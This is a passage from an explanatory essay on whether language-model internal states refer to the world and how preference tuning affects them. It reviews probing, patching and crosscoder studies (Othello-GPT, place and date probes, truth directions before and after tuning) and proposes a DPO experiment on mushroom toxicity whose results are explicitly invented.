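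Ratings may have contributed to a state's referential grounding even if the state existed before tuning. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, ratings could give an existing state a world-involving function by rewarding the answers it produces. The important measurements are therefore how strongly the state influences answers before and after tuning, and which labels change that influence.

### Reading, changing and comparing internal states

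As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from these vectors, such as the latitude of a named city. If the probe works for cities outside its training data, the activations carry information about latitude. But the model may never use that information, or the probe may have inferred latitude from something simpler. If the activations record only which country a city is in, a probe can learn each country's average latitude and still make passable predictions.

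An *intervention* tests whether a state affects the output. Researchers change an activation as the model runs, for instance by adding a direction they found with a probe, and check whether the answer changes as expected. In *patching*, they replace an activation with one recorded on a different text. An intervention can mislead if the direction doesn't represent what the researchers think it does. Suppose a model answers "TRUE" after true statements, and researchers find a direction just before the answer that separates true statements from false ones. That direction may encode only which word comes next, and adding it would still change the answer.

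A *crosscoder* describes the activations of two models with one dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Feature $j$ has the same strength $f_j(x)$ in both models for a text $x$, but a separate direction in each:

$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a feature both models share can appear to exist only in the chat model because its base direction shrinks to zero during training. The original crosscoder keeps few features active by penalizing each one's strength times the combined length of its two directions. For a shared feature of strength $f$ with directions of length 1, the penalty is $f(1+1)=2f$. Splitting it into a "base-only" and a "chat-only" feature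 gives $f(1+0)+f(0+1)$, which is also $2f$, so the penalty does not favor the correct description, a single shared feature.

### The board in a model of game transcripts

The best evidence that text alone can produce a state that tracks the world comes from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. The model's vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that started with one particular opening move (of four possible) had an error rate of only 0.02%.

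Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe was wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on about 26%. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc alternates between "mine" and "yours". With these labels, a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the model.

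Nanda and colleagues also changed the encoded board. They added a direction that turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72, when the predictions still fitted the original board, to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' interventions worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model couldn't have learned the right moves for those boards from transcripts.

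The encoded board doesn't explain everything the model does. Late in a game, the model often identifies the legal moves in a layer before the complete board appears. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But changing the encoded board in 1,000 late positions changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model probably uses both the board and a shortcut.

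*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical review, still treats Othello-GPT, which was trained without human raters, as strong evidence that a model can track external states. But Othello is an unusually favorable case, because the moves in a transcript determine the position on the board, and a short program could compute the position from them.

### Colors, places and dates

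Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether models trained on text encode how people perceive colors. They warned that a complete match is unlikely, because many things besides perception shape how people use color terms. Patel and Pavlick scored models' answers in experiments that included giving coordinates for "cyan", so their results are at most indirect evidence about internal states.

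In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from the base versions of Llama 2. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name to predict the place's coordinates. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates and 84% of the variation in when historical figures died.

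Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could predict locations from country membership alone, so they also trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. Lower is better, and chance is 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 in the ordinary test to 0.16 when the country was left out of training. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a map. *More than Correlation* (2023) used similar probes on two other models and drew a stronger conclusion, that the models had spontaneously learned the geometry of the world.

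Later work corrected this. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, so that a name shared by two places didn't cause confusion. The table gives the share of variation that each kind of vector accounted for, with 1 as perfect:

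| Source of the vectors | Latitude / longitude | Median error in location | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors averaged over a name's words (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Static vectors can do this because people use similar words to write about neighboring places. Names of places farther east, for example, have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Most of the score comes from getting the country right. Guessing the average location of a place's true country would score 0.96 on latitude, higher than any of the models. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.36. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, every kind of vector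 did worse than always guessing that continent's average.

The same problem affects probes for inner states. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each of a set of stories written by a language model that had been told not to name the character's emotion. The averages were enough to identify the correct emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of stories.

Llama's smaller error in kilometers is an advantage over the static vectors, especially since Llama had to disambiguate the place names itself. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models, and his method can't test interventions, including those Gurnee and Tegmark made on single neurons. His results count against treating a successful probe as evidence of a map, but they don't show that the activations lack information about places, because word associations also carry that information.

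### Why a matching structure is not reference

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such structures come from. In many models, the vectors for the 12 months form a circle. Training on word co-occurrence gives words $i$ and $j$ vectors whose product is approximately

$$w_i\cdot w_j\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

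$P_{ij}$ is how often the two words occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each occurs. In real text, this quantity depends mostly on how many months apart the two are. If we place month $i$ on a unit circle at an angle of $30i$ degrees, the dot product of two months' vectors is $\cos(30(i-j)^\circ)$, which depends only on the gap. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces circles for repeating sequences and curved lines for sequences such as historical years. They also find these shapes in large language models.

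The circle remains even when researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months, because the time of year affects how often many other words appear. The structure therefore carries information about the seasons. But the 12 hours on a clock face would fit the circle just as well. Even if we know that the points represent months, we can label them in 24 ways that keep neighboring months together, because there are 12 starting points and two directions. Researchers know which point is July because they know which word produced it.

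Othello has the same problem, since rotating the board 180 degrees changes neither the rules nor the starting position. Also, a computer generated the 20 million training games, so the model's states had no physical board to refer to. At most, they refer to abstract positions in a game.

The interventions on Othello-GPT show that the model uses its internal board state to choose moves, which a structural match alone can't show. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that training preserved the state because it tracks the board. The order of the months on a circle doesn't show that training preserved the circle for a similar reason.

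### What tuning leaves in place

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's finished Instruct version and with a version that the Tulu 3 developers had only instruction-tuned. They gave the models four solved examples and asked them to label statements as TRUE or FALSE. To find where the models store the relevant facts, they took pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", patched activations from the true statement into the false one, and mapped which activations pushed the answer toward TRUE.

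Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. These correlations may overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, which counts positions that matter in neither model as agreement. They also scaled each map to its own range, so the maps can't show whether the same activations affect answers more strongly after tuning.

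Patching the base model's activations into the tuned models almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning preserves the old representations of facts and adds new ones. Alternatively, the base model may be unable to use activations that tuning has rescaled or shifted, even if they contain no new facts.

They also found a "truthfulness direction" in each model by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The table shows the effect of adding or subtracting the *base* model's direction in both models. The effect is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model becomes certain of the opposite answer.

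| Statements about | Accuracy in base model | Accuracy in Instruct | Effect in base model | Effect in Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 95.9% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 98.9% | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 92.2% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 96.5% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 92.0% | 95.1% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Miscellaneous facts | 77.1% | 80.9% | 0.61 | 0.66 |

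In the Instruct model, the base model's direction classified statements about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did, with average accuracies of 93.2% and 92.7%. The model therefore had this direction before tuning, whatever it encodes. The large rise for cities suggests that tuning may sometimes separate true statements from false ones more cleanly along an existing direction.

The average effect was 0.74 in the base model, 0.78 in Instruct, and 0.82 in the version with instruction tuning alone. Tuning may have made the direction slightly more influential, but ratings aren't needed for a rise of this size. The difference between the two tuned versions doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because different developers tuned them on different data.

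The direction may also partly encode the model's next word. Du and colleagues measured it at the last token before the answer, and the correct answer to every true statement was the word TRUE. They tested each direction on topics they hadn't used to find it, but the answer words were the same for all topics. Having the model answer with arbitrary symbols whose meanings change from prompt to prompt would separate the truth of a statement from the model's next word.

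The refusal results show that the method can detect a change. Adding the base model's refusal direction made Instruct refuse only 8% of harmless requests, while adding Instruct's own direction made it refuse all of them. This difference makes sense because web text contains far more information about cities and inventors than about which requests a chatbot should decline.

### Changes in use and features that seem new

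Tuning can also change a model's behavior while barely changing the relevant parts. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic. The vectors they had identified among its parameters as promoting toxic words hardly changed. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means an identical direction. The model could still produce toxic text if someone activated those vectors, but after DPO it activated them less on its own.

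*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found this explanation incomplete. Setting only the toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations produced just 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction came from elsewhere in the network. The same could be true of factual accuracy, so a study that finds the base model's truth direction intact after tuning still has to measure how much of the improvement in accuracy depends on it.

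Crosscoders can search for changes without choosing a concept beforehand. Minder and colleagues applied them to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. The researchers then checked how much each feature helped to reconstruct the *base* model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

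They calculated $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is close to 0 if a feature is specific to the chat model and close to 1 if both models have it. Checks based on this ratio indicated that most of the 3,176 features weren't specific to the chat model. A newer crosscoder largely avoids the problem because it limits the *number* of active features, and splitting a shared feature in two would count twice toward that limit.

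To test whether the remaining features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and let the later layers of the chat model finish the computation. At the start of an answer, the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's real predictions, and the other half closed 6%. But over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to describe mattered at least as much as its entire dictionary. That part could contain whatever produces the factual content later in an answer.

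About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Others responded to requests for harmful instructions, questions about the model's own feelings, or false information from the user. The false-information feature is the most relevant to grounding, but it doesn't show that tuning taught the model which statements are false. If base models already distinguish true from false statements, as Du and colleagues' results suggest, the new feature may combine that distinction with the context of answering a mistaken user.

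Minder and colleagues say that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different texts. They also compared finished models, so the features could come from any part of Gemma's post-training.

### A test of selection by ratings

None of these studies tunes copies of one model on different labels and then measures how much the same factual state influences each copy. Researchers could run such a test with mushrooms, starting by looking for a direction in a base model's activations that separates poisonous species from edible ones. They should look at the tokens of the species' name, well before the answer, so that the direction can't simply encode the next word. They should also include species with misleading names, such as the edible "trumpet of the dead", to check that the direction tracks more than frightening words.

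Next, they would tune copies of the model with DPO on pairs of answers, one calling a species poisonous and the other calling it safe. Raters with a field guide would label the pairs for one copy. Each of the other copies would get the same labels shuffled, labels that always favor the longer answer, or the base model's own labels.

The DPO loss predicts what should happen. Let $s$ be 1 if the state indicates that a species is poisonous and −1 if it indicates that it is safe, and let $z$ be 1 or −1 depending on which answer the label favors. Suppose tuning can change only $w$, the weight with which the state affects the log odds of answering "poisonous", starting from $w_0$. The loss and its slope at the start are then

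$$\mathcal{L}(w)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\tau(w-w_0)\,sz\big)\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}'(w_0)=-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[sz]=-\frac{\tau}{2}(2k-1)$$

where $k$ is the share of labels that agree with the state. If checked labels agree with it 90% of the time, the initial push toward a larger weight is $0.4\tau$. If half the species are poisonous, shuffled labels agree about half the time and the push is zero. The formula also shows why misleading names matter. A state that tracks frightening names gets the same push if it agrees with the labels equally often.

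After tuning, the researchers would measure the state's effect on species that didn't appear in the training pairs:

$$E=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h+cv)-\ell(h-cv)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the direction with length 1, $c$ is how much activations normally vary along it in that copy, and $\ell$ is the log odds of answering "poisonous". Using $c$ prevents a copy with larger activations from getting a different score for that reason alone. A copy that just calls every mushroom poisonous wouldn't score higher either, because adding a constant to both log odds cancels out. These results are invented:

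| Labels used for tuning | Accuracy of a probe for poison | Effect $E$ | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 88% | 0.8 | 60% |
| Raters with a field guide | 88% | 1.6 | 74% |
| The same labels, shuffled | 88% | 0.9 | 62% |
| Longer answer wins | 88% | 0.9 | 63% |
| Base model's own labels | 88% | 1.2 | 69% |

This pattern would support selection by ratings. The state carries no more information than before, but it influences answers much more after tuning on checked labels than after tuning on shuffled labels or labels for length. The 0.4 advantage over the base model's own labels is what the raters and their field guide added to the model's existing judgment. If the probe's accuracy had risen, tuning would also have improved the state itself. If the effect had risen just as much with shuffled labels, or if answers had improved while $E$ stayed the same, the experiment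 would give no reason to think that ratings selected this state.

The pattern should also hold for species with misleading names. If the copy tuned on checked labels began to reject the trumpet of the dead, an edible mushroom, the ratings would have strengthened an internal state that tracks how dangerous a name sounds.

Selection concerns why a state gained its influence, so the researchers should also repeat the tuning with the state blocked. They would fix each activation's component along $v$ at its average value during training, then remove the block afterward. If accuracy normally rises by 14 points but rises by only 4 with the state blocked, most of the improvement depended on the information the state carried during tuning. If it rises by 14 points either way, the result is harder to interpret, because the network might store the same fact in several places and use another copy when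 one is blocked. The researchers would then have to find and block those copies too.
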